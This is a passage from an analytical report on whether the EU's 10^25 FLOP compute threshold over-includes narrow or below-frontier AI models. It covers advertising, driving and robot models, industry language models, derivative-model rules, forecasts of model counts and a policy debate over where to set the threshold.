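It is also unclear where one model ends and another begins. Meta splits its user-history model in two. A large offline part summarises each person's past behaviour and stores the result, and a smaller online part combines that summary with fresh information to rank advertisements within milliseconds. An auditor could count these as two models or as one system. Meta also transfers what GEM has learned to hundreds of smaller models, which do the work that users see. If GEM's compute were counted towards each of them, one large training effort would count as hundreds of models above the threshold. Counting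 GEM once makes more sense for judging over-inclusion, for the same reason that counting base models does.

### Driving models

Waymo, Google's sister company, has published the most useful technical study of driving models. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move over the next 11 seconds. The largest had 118 million parameters. The dataset held 541 million examples from 447,000 hours of driving, and each example had 849 tokens. One pass through all of it with the largest model would take at most

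6 × (118 × 10^6) × (541 × 10^6 × 849) ≈ 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 30,000 times below the threshold. The true compute is even lower, because each token goes through only part of the network. These research models therefore used less than 10^25 FLOP, but the study doesn't show whether the same is true of the models that drive Waymo's cars. The research models were given a summary of each scene, with road lines, traffic lights and the positions of other road users. A model that learned directly from camera video would process far more tokens.

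Waymo has some reason to use more compute, because models trained with more of it predicted better and failed less often when driving in simulation. But prediction error was improving more slowly at the largest amounts of compute, which may mean that the models were approaching the limit of what can be predicted, or that the dataset was too small. Under the study's scaling rules, a run at the threshold, with 30,000 times as much compute, would call for roughly 90 times as much data, or about 40 million hours of driving. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond anything Baniodeh and colleagues tested.

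The study also found that the best driving model for a given amount of compute has about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. A search that filters by size could therefore miss driving models. When Rahman and colleagues listed models that might exceed 10^23 FLOP but had no confirmed figure, they left out any with fewer than 3 billion parameters. An efficiently trained language model at 10^23 FLOP has around 30 billion parameters, well above that cutoff. If Waymo's ratio still holds at that scale, the equivalent driving model would have around 600 million parameters and would be left out.

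The computer in a car doesn't limit how much compute goes into training. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company first trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in its vehicles, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. One of the teachers could be above 10^25 FLOP, but Waymo doesn't give their size or training compute, so there is no basis for an estimate.

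Tesla has disclosed more about its chips than about its models. According to Converge Digest's *Tesla Activates Cortex 2 Data Center at GigaTexas*, the company listed its Cortex 1 cluster in early 2026 at more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Cortex 2, with more than 130,000, was just starting up. At 40% utilisation, Cortex 1 would perform 10^25 operations in about three days, or in about two months using only 5% of its capacity.

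Having enough chips is stronger evidence for Tesla's driving models than it was for OpenAI's Sora, because driving is one of the main uses of Tesla's chips. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) describes the company's AI infrastructure as the basis for its Robotaxi service and future robotics businesses. Cortex 1 could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations in a year, and training a driving model at the threshold would take less than 1% of them. Simulation, failed experiments and work on the Optimus robot must use a large share, and Tesla might prefer many modest training runs to one big one. Still, it would be a little surprising if no single driving model had received 1% of a year's capacity.

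### Robot models trained from scratch

Some robot models start from an existing language model and inherit its training compute. GEN-0, from the American start-up Generalist, does not, so its total includes only Generalist's own training. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes models with up to 7 billion parameters and a dataset of 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects. Its charts show compute only in relative units.

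Generalist also says that its systems could train on 6.85 years of experience per day, so one pass through the data would take about four and a half days. To perform 10^25 operations in that time at 40% utilisation, the company would have needed 65,000 H100s, far more than a start-up is likely to have had.

The amount of video gives a second estimate. Meta's Movie Gen used 288 tokens for each frame of its large clips. If GEN-0 did the same at 30 frames per second, 270,000 hours would supply 8.4 trillion tokens, and the usual formula gives

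6 × (7 × 10^9) × (8.4 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP

GEN-0 would have needed about 28 passes through the data to reach 10^25 FLOP. Generalist may have used several cameras or a different way of compressing video, so this estimate could be wrong by a factor of a few in either direction, but it would have to be wrong by much more than that to put GEN-0 above the threshold.

Generalist's *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, reports using more compute and over half a million hours of data to train GEN-0's successor, but gives no parameter count. One pass through 500,000 hours with a model of GEN-0's size would take about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so GEN-1 would need over 100 billion parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP in a single pass. It seems very unlikely to be that large, because it has to control a robot's hands in real time.

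Robot models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few generations. A model with six times as many parameters as GEN-0, trained on five times as much data, would be enough. Data used to be the main obstacle, because someone had to steer a robot through each task. Generalist instead trains its base models on recordings from cheap devices that people wear while they work, and in late 2025 it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. Generalist also found that models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving, which is a reason to build bigger ones.

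| System | Disclosed | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSTU, largest 2024 model | Yearly compute, by comparison with other models | 3 to 8 × 10^23 a year | Excluded |
| GEM, one run of two to four months | Rough chip count, utilisation | 2.4 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^25 | Possible |
| GEM, a year at the August 2026 rate | Same | 1.5 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 | Likely |
| Waymo's research models | Parameters, data | At most 3.3 × 10^20 per pass | Excluded |
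| Waymo's teacher models | Neither size nor compute | No estimate | Possible |
| Tesla's largest driving model | Size of the company's clusters | No estimate for one model | Likely |
| GEN-0 | Parameters, data, training speed | About 3.5 × 10^23 per pass | Very unlikely |
| GEN-1 | Data | About 6.5 × 10^23 per pass, if GEN-0's size | Very unlikely |

### How much a count of zero is worth

Finding no models above 10^25 FLOP in a field is good evidence that none exist only if the search would have found one. Suppose there is a 50% chance, before anyone looks, that a field has such a model. If a search would detect it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If a search would detect it only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 47%. Published biology models are close to the first case, and internal advertising systems are close to the second.

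It would help to search for organisations with enough chips to train very large models, instead of searching through model releases. Rahman and colleagues thought a list of such organisations would be useful, but compiling one was beyond the scope of their project. The list would have included Tesla and Meta's advertising division, though someone would still have had to ask each of them what it had trained.

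The 35 known models at the end of 2026 include three narrow ones, all video generators. Adding Meta's GEM and one Tesla driving model would make it 5 of 37, or 14%. Other companies with huge recommendation businesses, such as Google, ByteDance and Amazon, have the same incentives as Meta, and ten unseen narrow systems would raise the share to 13 of 45, or 29%. Narrow models would equal general ones only if there were 29 unseen narrow systems and no unseen language models, which is hard to believe because developers keep some language models private too. General language models are therefore very probably the majority. But video generators are probably not the only narrow models above 10^25 FLOP, since a single advertising or driving system above that level would be a counterexample.

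## Language models built for one industry or task

Two of the 30 language models on Epoch AI's list have a stated special purpose. The Saudi oil company Aramco built Metabrain for its own industry, and Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B largely so that developers could use it to generate training data for other models. Both have numerical compute estimates, which the video generators Sora and Veo lack. If these two language models count as narrow, they are therefore stronger evidence than Sora and Veo that the EU threshold already covers narrow models.

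### Metabrain

Aramco announced Metabrain in March 2024. According to Middle East AI News' *World's largest industrial LLM revealed!*, the model has 250 billion parameters, and Aramco trained it on 7 trillion tokens of public and internal data:

6 × (250 × 10^9) × (7 × 10^12) ≈ 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists Aramco's Metabrain at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The unrounded estimate is only 5% above the threshold, and it is based on round parameter and token counts from a product launch. If Aramco trained the model on 6.6 trillion tokens and rounded up, Metabrain is below the threshold. It is also below if it is a mixture of experts, because only the active parameters would count.

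Aramco's training compute can't be estimated from its hardware, because its executives have mentioned Nvidia clusters without giving a number of chips. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 2,600 H100s running for four months at 40% utilisation, which Aramco could easily afford.

It is also unclear what the 7 trillion tokens were. AGBI's *Aramco launches world's first industrial AI model* (2024) calls them "data points" that the company gathered over its 90-year history. *Remarks by Mr. Ahmad O. Khowaiter at the Global AI Summit 2024* (Al-Khowaiter, 2024) mentions only decades of proprietary data. But company documents are very unlikely to have supplied 7 trillion tokens of text, since that would take about 213 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 novels, a day for 90 years.

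So either most of the text was public, or many of the data points were measurements. Aramco has plenty of measurements. In *Remarks by Ahmad O. Al-Khowaiter at LEAP 2025*, Al-Khowaiter (2025) said that the company collects information from 10 billion data points every day, which would add up to 7 trillion in under two years.

Aramco's Metabrain seems more likely to have been trained mostly on public text than mostly on sensor readings, which would make it an ordinary language model with extra knowledge of oil rather than a narrow model. Aramco calls it a large language model, and in 2025 the company introduced a separate model, MetaBrain for Plants, to handle streams of measurements from its facilities.

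In *LEAP24*, Aramco's chief executive, Nasser (2024), said Metabrain was helping to analyse drilling plans and geological data, compare past drilling times with costs, and recommend well options. He expected it to forecast prices for refined products and offer geopolitical insights later. Fortune (2024) adds that it can predict output and drilling speeds. These uses all serve an oil company, but a model that can discuss both geology and geopolitics probably has fairly general language skills. Neither source gives test scores, so outsiders can't check what else it can do.

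Metabrain is therefore probably a general model made for a company in one industry, though there is little evidence for this. Aramco may not even use the version on the list. Al-Khowaiter said in 2025 that the business was using a 70-billion-parameter Metabrain. Training a model of that size on 7 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold.

### Nemotron-4 340B

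Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that the model has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. English text made up 70% of the training data and included web pages, news, scientific papers and books. Text in 53 languages made up another 15%, and code in 43 programming languages made up the remaining 15%.

The report also gives the speed of the training run, so the hardware method can check the total. For most of the run, Nvidia used 6,144 H100s at 41% utilisation. Each step took 8 seconds and processed 2,304 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so 7.6 trillion tokens took about 805,000 steps, or 75 days:

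6,144 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.41 × (6.44 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The total is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP with the two smaller opening stages included, assuming that the last trillion tokens took as much compute per token. The two methods give results within a few per cent of each other, so Nemotron is one of the most certain entries on the list.

Nvidia recommends Nemotron-4 340B "especially for generating synthetic data to train smaller language models". For *Nemotron-H* (2025), a later family of models, Nvidia used it to turn technical web pages into dialogues between an expert and a beginner. This expanded a collection of mathematical text from 14 billion tokens to over 100 billion and raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 18 points.

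Writing useful training data on many subjects requires a model that knows about those subjects. Nemotron's base version scored 81.1% on MMLU, between Llama-3 70B (79.5%) and Alibaba's Qwen-2 72B (84.2%). The version trained to follow instructions solved 92.3% of the GSM8K problems and 73.2% of those in HumanEval, a programming test. Nemotron is a general language model, and writing training data is just one of the things it can do.

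Nvidia released one narrow version, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. It has a different final layer, which rates text on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and it can't write anything. Developers use it to sort good synthetic data from bad. It had the highest score on RewardBench, a test for models of this kind, when Nvidia published it. Its training compute includes the base model's 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it above the threshold, but Epoch AI's list doesn't count it separately.

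The table shows the share of specialised models for each way of classifying Metabrain and Nemotron. The last column also includes the three video generators.

| Language models classed as specialised | Share of the 25 models with numerical estimates | Share of all 33 models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 (0%) | 3 (9%) |
| Metabrain only | 1 (4%) | 4 (12%) |
| Metabrain and Nemotron | 2 (8%) | 5 (15%) |

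Even the broadest classification leaves general models at 85% of the list.

### Specialised versions of general models

Developers usually make a specialised language model by training a general one further. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex is a version of GPT-5 for programming, and Google has adapted its Gemini models to medicine (Med-Gemini) and to controlling robots (Gemini Robotics).

The training compute of a model fine-tuned for one industry or task includes its base model's compute, as it did for Nvidia's Cosmos derivatives. Epoch AI uses this rule in its database and records the compute for fine-tuning in a separate field. The rule makes sense because most of a fine-tuned model's abilities come from its base. If GPT-5 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-5-Codex took at least that much, even if the extra training in programming added only 1%.

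The choice of base model can therefore matter far more than the specialised training. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes an oil-industry model called ELLM, which a Houston software company made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 on technical papers. The largest version has 70 billion parameters. If its base took about as much compute as Llama-3 70B (6.3 × 10^24 FLOP), the company would have had to train it on almost 9 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. If the company had started with Llama 3.1 405B, ELLM would have exceeded the threshold before any fine-tuning.

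Epoch AI excludes derivative models from its projections because they could be numerous and are hard to track, though it accepts that some could be important in their own right. Its database lists a base model for 709 entries but fine-tuning compute for only 260, so the compute used to specialise known derivatives is usually missing.

Counting specialised versions could reverse the result. If developers had made one coding version and one medical version of each of the 30 language models on the list, 63 of the 93 models above the threshold (68%) would be specialised.

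However, many of those 63 would still be general-purpose models in practice. Nvidia fine-tuned Nemotron in stages, starting with code alone. After that first stage, the model still answered 72.2% of MMLU's exam questions correctly, compared with 78.7% at the end of fine-tuning. A coding model like this has most of its base model's general knowledge, and may have most of the base model's dangerous abilities too. The reward version is different because it can't produce text.

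Some developers use distillation, which means training a new model to imitate a larger one. Google used it to make Gemini Robotics respond fast enough to control a robot. The European Commission doesn't require developers to count the larger model's training compute toward the new model's total. A distilled robot model could therefore be below the threshold even if the model it imitates is far above it.

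### The EU's one-third test

In the EU, whether a derivative counts as a new model depends on who makes it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a large pre-training run and any further training by the same developer as one model. GPT-5-Codex would therefore be the same model as GPT-5, and Nemotron's reward version the same model as Nemotron. The Commission's compute test for a new model applies only to other companies, according to *EU Commission* (2025) by the law firm Orrick.

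A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger.

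A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's 10^25 threshold. To use that much on a modification, a company would have to train the model on over 5 trillion additional tokens. Few modifications come close. The extra training for DeepSeek-R1 took about a quarter as much compute as its base model, and Epoch AI estimates that the extra training for o1 and o3 took at most 30% as much as GPT-4o. All three would not meet the one-third test even if another company had done the extra training.

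The high bar is meant to exempt most fine-tuning so that developers can build on existing models without much regulatory burden, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A hospital that uses its own records to fine-tune a model above the threshold will almost never take on a model provider's duties. If a company's modification does meet the bar and the original model is already classed as a systemic risk, the company has to notify the Commission and assess the risks itself, but its technical documentation only has to cover the modification.

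Often a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. The Commission then uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. This makes the cutoff much lower for models whose developers publish little. By Epoch AI's estimate, a third of Grok 4's compute is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the substitute figure for models with systemic risk.

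The test also appears to leave a small gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The resulting model is above the threshold, at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but the second company isn't the provider of a new model by this test because it added only 31% of the original compute. The first company's model is below 10^25. This can happen only if the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still decide that the second company is a provider, because it treats the one-third figure as indicative.

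### Single-field models trained from scratch

No language model from 2025 or 2026 is publicly known to have been trained from scratch for a single field with more than 10^25 FLOP. In finance, the best-known attempt is still BloombergGPT from 2023, which has 50 billion parameters and took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In programming, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder from 2025 has 35 billion active parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them code. That comes to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixth of the threshold.

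A shortage of specialised text makes it hard for a language model trained only on one field to reach 10^25 FLOP. Nemotron's training data included about 1.35 trillion tokens of code. A model would need about 1.2 trillion active parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP in one pass through that code alone. Fields such as medicine and finance have much less text than programming does. Starting from a general model is also far cheaper than training from scratch, and the general knowledge is useful in specialised work.

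A private specialized model above 10^25 FLOP could still have escaped notice. Epoch AI searched for lesser-known language models using their scores on general tests. A specialized model might do badly on those tests, and a bank or hedge fund has little reason to publish its scores. The largest financial firms can afford a training run of that size.

The most likely candidate among announced models is a larger version of Metabrain. Aramco promised a trillion-parameter version by the end of 2024, and Al-Khowaiter said in 2025 that it was still in development. If all its parameters are active and Aramco trains it on the same 7 trillion tokens, it will take 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas the 250-billion-parameter version barely reaches the threshold.

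## General models far below the largest training runs

Most of the general models on Epoch AI's list are now small compared with the largest training runs. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gave a numerical estimate in June 2025, 19 used less than a tenth of the compute of xAI's Grok-3, the largest on the list at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. All 19 are language models. The list has only three video generators, and counting Metabrain and Nemotron as specialised would bring the number of narrow models to only five. If the EU threshold covers too many models today, weak general models are much more likely to be the reason than narrow ones.

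### How the count changes with the yardstick

Six of the 25 models used more than a tenth of Grok-3's compute, or 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP: Grok-3 itself, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude Sonnet 4. The other 19 used less. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is now Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which raises the cut-off to 5 × 10^25. The same 19 models are below the new cut-off, but Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude Sonnet 4 are now exactly at it. Adding Grok 4 and GPT-5 brings the number of models with estimates to 27, and GPT-5 is also at the cut-off.

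| Yardstick | A tenth of it (FLOP) | Models below a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 19 of 25 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^25 | 19 of 25, with two on the line |
| A hypothetical run of 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 | 23 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4, leaving out xAI's largest models | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6 of 24 |
| The largest run when each model came out | varies | 2 of 25 |

Eight models on the June 2025 list have no compute estimate. Even if all eight used more than a tenth of Grok 4's compute, 19 of the 35 known models (54%) would still be below-frontier. Estimates based on test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If every estimate below the cut-off were too low by that much, 12 models would remain below it.

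The count depends heavily on xAI, though. Without Grok-3 and Grok 4, the largest run would be Claude Opus 4's, speculatively estimated at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and only six models would be below a tenth of that. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model to date, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A model trained with a tenth of Grok 4's compute is therefore not necessarily much less capable than the best models.

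### Most of these models were large when they came out

A model above 10^25 FLOP can be below-frontier only if another model has used more than 10^26. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to be above that level is Grok-3, released in February 2025. Until then, the largest estimate was 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and a tenth of that is half the EU threshold. So every model on the list released before Grok-3 was near the frontier at the time, including those that had barely passed 10^25.

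Only two of the 25 models were below-frontier when they were released. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week after Grok-3 with about 7% of its compute, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra followed in April 2025 with about 2% of Grok-3's compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might not belong in this group, because Epoch AI's estimate for it ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and the top of that range is more than a fifth of Grok-3's total. It was also one of the leading models for programming when Anthropic released it, so it is a poor example of a weak model.

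A video generator is narrow from release, but the other 17 models became candidates for over-inclusion only because developers later trained larger ones. Today's largest models will become candidates in the same way. Grok-3, for example, will be below-frontier once someone trains a model with more than 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP. If training compute for leading language models keeps growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured, a run of that size would come about 17 months after Grok 4, around December 2026. No run that large is publicly known.

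### The models just above the threshold

The general models that only just exceed 10^25 FLOP are the clearest candidates for over-inclusion. They include Inflection-2 (1.0 × 10^25), Mistral Large (1.1 × 10^25), Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10^25) and GLM-4 (1.2 × 10^25). Each of these four used between 2% and 2.4% of Grok 4's compute.

There is good evidence that models just above the threshold often did no better on tests than models from the same period below it, which suggests that the threshold doesn't separate capable models from less capable ones. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which was above the threshold, scored three points lower on MMLU than Alibaba's Qwen-2 72B, which was well below it and used only a sixth as much compute.

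Epoch AI's checks of its method for imputing training compute give a broader comparison, because each imputed figure combines a model's results on several tests. Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama-3 70B were both below the EU threshold, but their scores were typical of models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, respectively. Both imputed figures are higher than the actual compute of Inflection-2, Mistral Large, Pangu Ultra and GLM-4. If those four performed about as well as their compute would predict, Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama-3 70B would have outperformed them.

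Inflection AI's models suggest the same. If Inflection-2.5 used only 40% of GPT-4's compute, as the company stated, it is below the threshold even though it is better than the company's other model, which is above it.

Huawei trained Pangu Ultra with almost the same compute as Inflection-2, but more than a year later, when it could draw on better methods. Pangu Ultra could therefore be a much stronger model, but a rule based on compute would treat the two alike.

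### How many there will be by 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed fixed thresholds and how many will be close to the largest run. Kumar was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation where Manning works. They estimated how much computing AI companies would do in total, then divided it among models of different sizes:

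1. They assumed that the total would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, with three times as much weight on a forecast of 3.4-fold growth as on the 6.3-fold growth in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023.
2. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, serving customers and other uses.
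3. They assumed that the largest model each year would take between about 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among size bands as developers had done in the past. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest received 90% of it, and those in the next band down received about 9%.
5. They drew models at random from each band until its compute ran out, repeated this 1,000 times, and reported the median and the range that held 90% of the results.

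| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The first three counts are running totals, while the last column covers only models released in that year. The medians give a rough idea of how many models will be below-frontier. If the largest run at the end of 2026 is just over 10^27 FLOP, a model needs more than 10^26 FLOP to be within a factor of ten of it, so about 53 of the 77 models above the EU threshold (69%) would be below-frontier. In the median forecast for the end of 2028, a few models exceed 10^28 FLOP, so at least 138 of 165 models (84%) would be below-frontier.

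The number near the frontier stays between 14 and 16 because of the way the forecast works. Suppose the largest model takes a share *s* of a year's training compute, and the compute going to models up to a given size is proportional to that size, as it roughly was in the historical data. A band of slightly larger models then gets as much compute as a band of slightly smaller ones with the same width in FLOP, but each larger model uses up more of it. Adding up the models from a tenth of the largest size to the full size gives

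models within a factor of ten of the largest ≈ ln(10) / *s*

The middle of Kumar and Manning's range for *s* is about 16%, which gives 2.3 / 0.16 ≈ 14 models. Total compute is not in the formula, so growth in compute alone does not change the result. The result depends only on the largest model's share of compute. A 5% share gives 46 models, and a 50% share gives about 5.

The stable count therefore follows from assuming that *s* has no trend after 2024. Earlier years were less steady. The largest model used 46% of known training compute in 2020, 15% in 2022 and about 10% in 2024. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A threshold tied to the largest run would probably cover far fewer models than a fixed one by 2028, but a regulator shouldn't rely on it covering 15 models every year.

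### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI started from the largest training run instead of the industry's total. It projected how much developers would spend on chips for that run, how much computing each dollar would buy and how long the run would last. In the median scenario, these projections imply that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, which requires a computing cluster costing $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI then assumed that the number of notable models released each year would grow by 18% annually, and distributed their sizes below the largest run's according to the pattern seen since 2010.

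The median result is about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. In a conservative scenario, investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up, giving about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. An aggressive scenario, with a trillion-dollar cluster and many more competitors, gives about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

Epoch AI expects the number of models per year near the largest run to grow 11% annually and reach 11 by 2030, which implies about 7 in 2026. This is half of Kumar and Manning's figure but within their range. Under both forecasts, over-inclusion grows because a fixed threshold covers more and more models trained with far less compute than the largest.

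Both forecasts also probably undercount models far below the frontier. They use Epoch AI's notable models, and a model far below the frontier is less likely to set a record or attract enough citations to qualify. When Epoch AI made its forecast, it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI warns that the true number of models two to three orders of magnitude below the largest run could be four or more times its projection. By the end of 2028, 10^25 FLOP could be three orders of magnitude below the largest run, so Kumar and Manning's median of 165 looks more like a minimum.

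### The forecasts so far

Every actual count for 2020 to 2023 fell within the 90% range given by Kumar and Manning's method, including the count of four models above 10^25 FLOP in 2023. This was not an independent test, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023. The method also gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, compared with the 24 that Epoch AI had found, but for that year they set the size of the largest model by hand.

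The forecast's median for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP. Continuing the 2024 pace of two new models a month gives a similar figure of about 70, but this is weak support for the forecast because it is also an extrapolation. Outsiders can name only 35 such models, which is below the forecast range, but this doesn't refute the forecast because so few developers now publish details.

The gap is wider at 10^26 FLOP. Three models have published estimates above that level: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4. GPT-4.5 may be a fourth, since the hardware OpenAI probably used suggests more compute than the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's list. Kumar and Manning expected 24 such models by the end of 2026, with a range of 12 to 38, and Epoch AI expected about 30. Missing disclosures must explain part of the shortfall, but developers also appear to have trained fewer models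 of this size than the forecasters expected. OpenAI very probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models are below 10^26 FLOP.

A lack of chips did not force the companies into these choices. Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, which implies hundreds of millions for 10^26. That is a few per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Companies can spend the money on experiments instead, and Transformer quotes Epoch AI's Josh You saying that they are putting a lot of compute into testing which training recipes work best. Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% of all AI computing would go into training released models, so their forecast would be too high if experiments and serving customers took more computing than they allowed for. Epoch AI left better training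 methods out of its inputs because it found little evidence on how they affect investment.

### David Sacks's objection to a line at 10^25

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP but below the frontier became a political issue in the United States in October 2026, when a draft safety bill written by Anthropic began to circulate in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of a post in which he asked whether that figure was still the frontier. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

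Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that complying with safety rules has fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb more easily than small firms and independent developers. A low threshold would then protect established companies from competition, even if unintentionally. Sacks also said that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, though EconoTimes reports no evidence for this figure. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used 50 times the threshold.

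Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers many models far below the largest training run, as the count of 19 out of 25 shows. There is much less evidence that it covers small developers. An independent developer can't train such a model from scratch, and the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 companies. Nine large or very well-funded companies, such as Google, OpenAI, Huawei and Aramco, made 27 of them. The other six came from Inflection AI, Mistral and Zhipu AI, which are small next to Google, but a company that can spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run can usually also afford the cost of some paperwork.

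This could change, and Sacks's prediction was about what would "eventually" happen. Epoch AI expects the computing power a dollar buys to grow about 1.3-fold a year, so a training run that cost $30 million in 2025 would cost about $8 million in 2030, and many more start-ups could afford one. But most technology companies have no reason to train a large model from scratch when they can adapt someone else's, so the prediction about most of Silicon Valley holds only if a law also covers companies that do this.

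### Sam McCandlish's answer

Sacks's argument assumes that a model trained with far less compute than the largest is also far less capable. A statement published on 4 December 2026 by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, makes this hard to maintain. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less, and that these include models that advanced the frontier of what AI can do.

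If so, some of the most capable models of 2026 used less than a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, released in 2025. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

McCandlish reached the opposite conclusion to Sacks about where to set the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own could miss highly capable models. Anthropic earlier supported 10^26 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, although it can't see their figures.

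Anthropic has an interest in this argument because the low figures support the threshold it is lobbying for and make the company look efficient to customers and investors. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information weakened the company's competitive position, and the statement is specific enough that a regulator with access to the company's records could check it.

McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish clarified that the totals include training after pre-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is compatible with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. A company that released many mid-sized models and a few huge ones could truthfully say the same thing. Nesov guesses that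 several models in Anthropic's Opus series are below 10^26 FLOP.

McCandlish's remark that the lower threshold would cover more Claude models implies only that some were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so it is uncertain whether any of them would count as below-frontier here. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would count, since it used 8% of Grok 4's compute, but one trained with 9 × 10^25 used 18% and would not.

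### Why less compute need not mean less capable

The link from more compute to lower loss and more capabilities holds when the training method stays the same. Better methods get more out of each operation, so a fairer comparison between two models would use

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the training method

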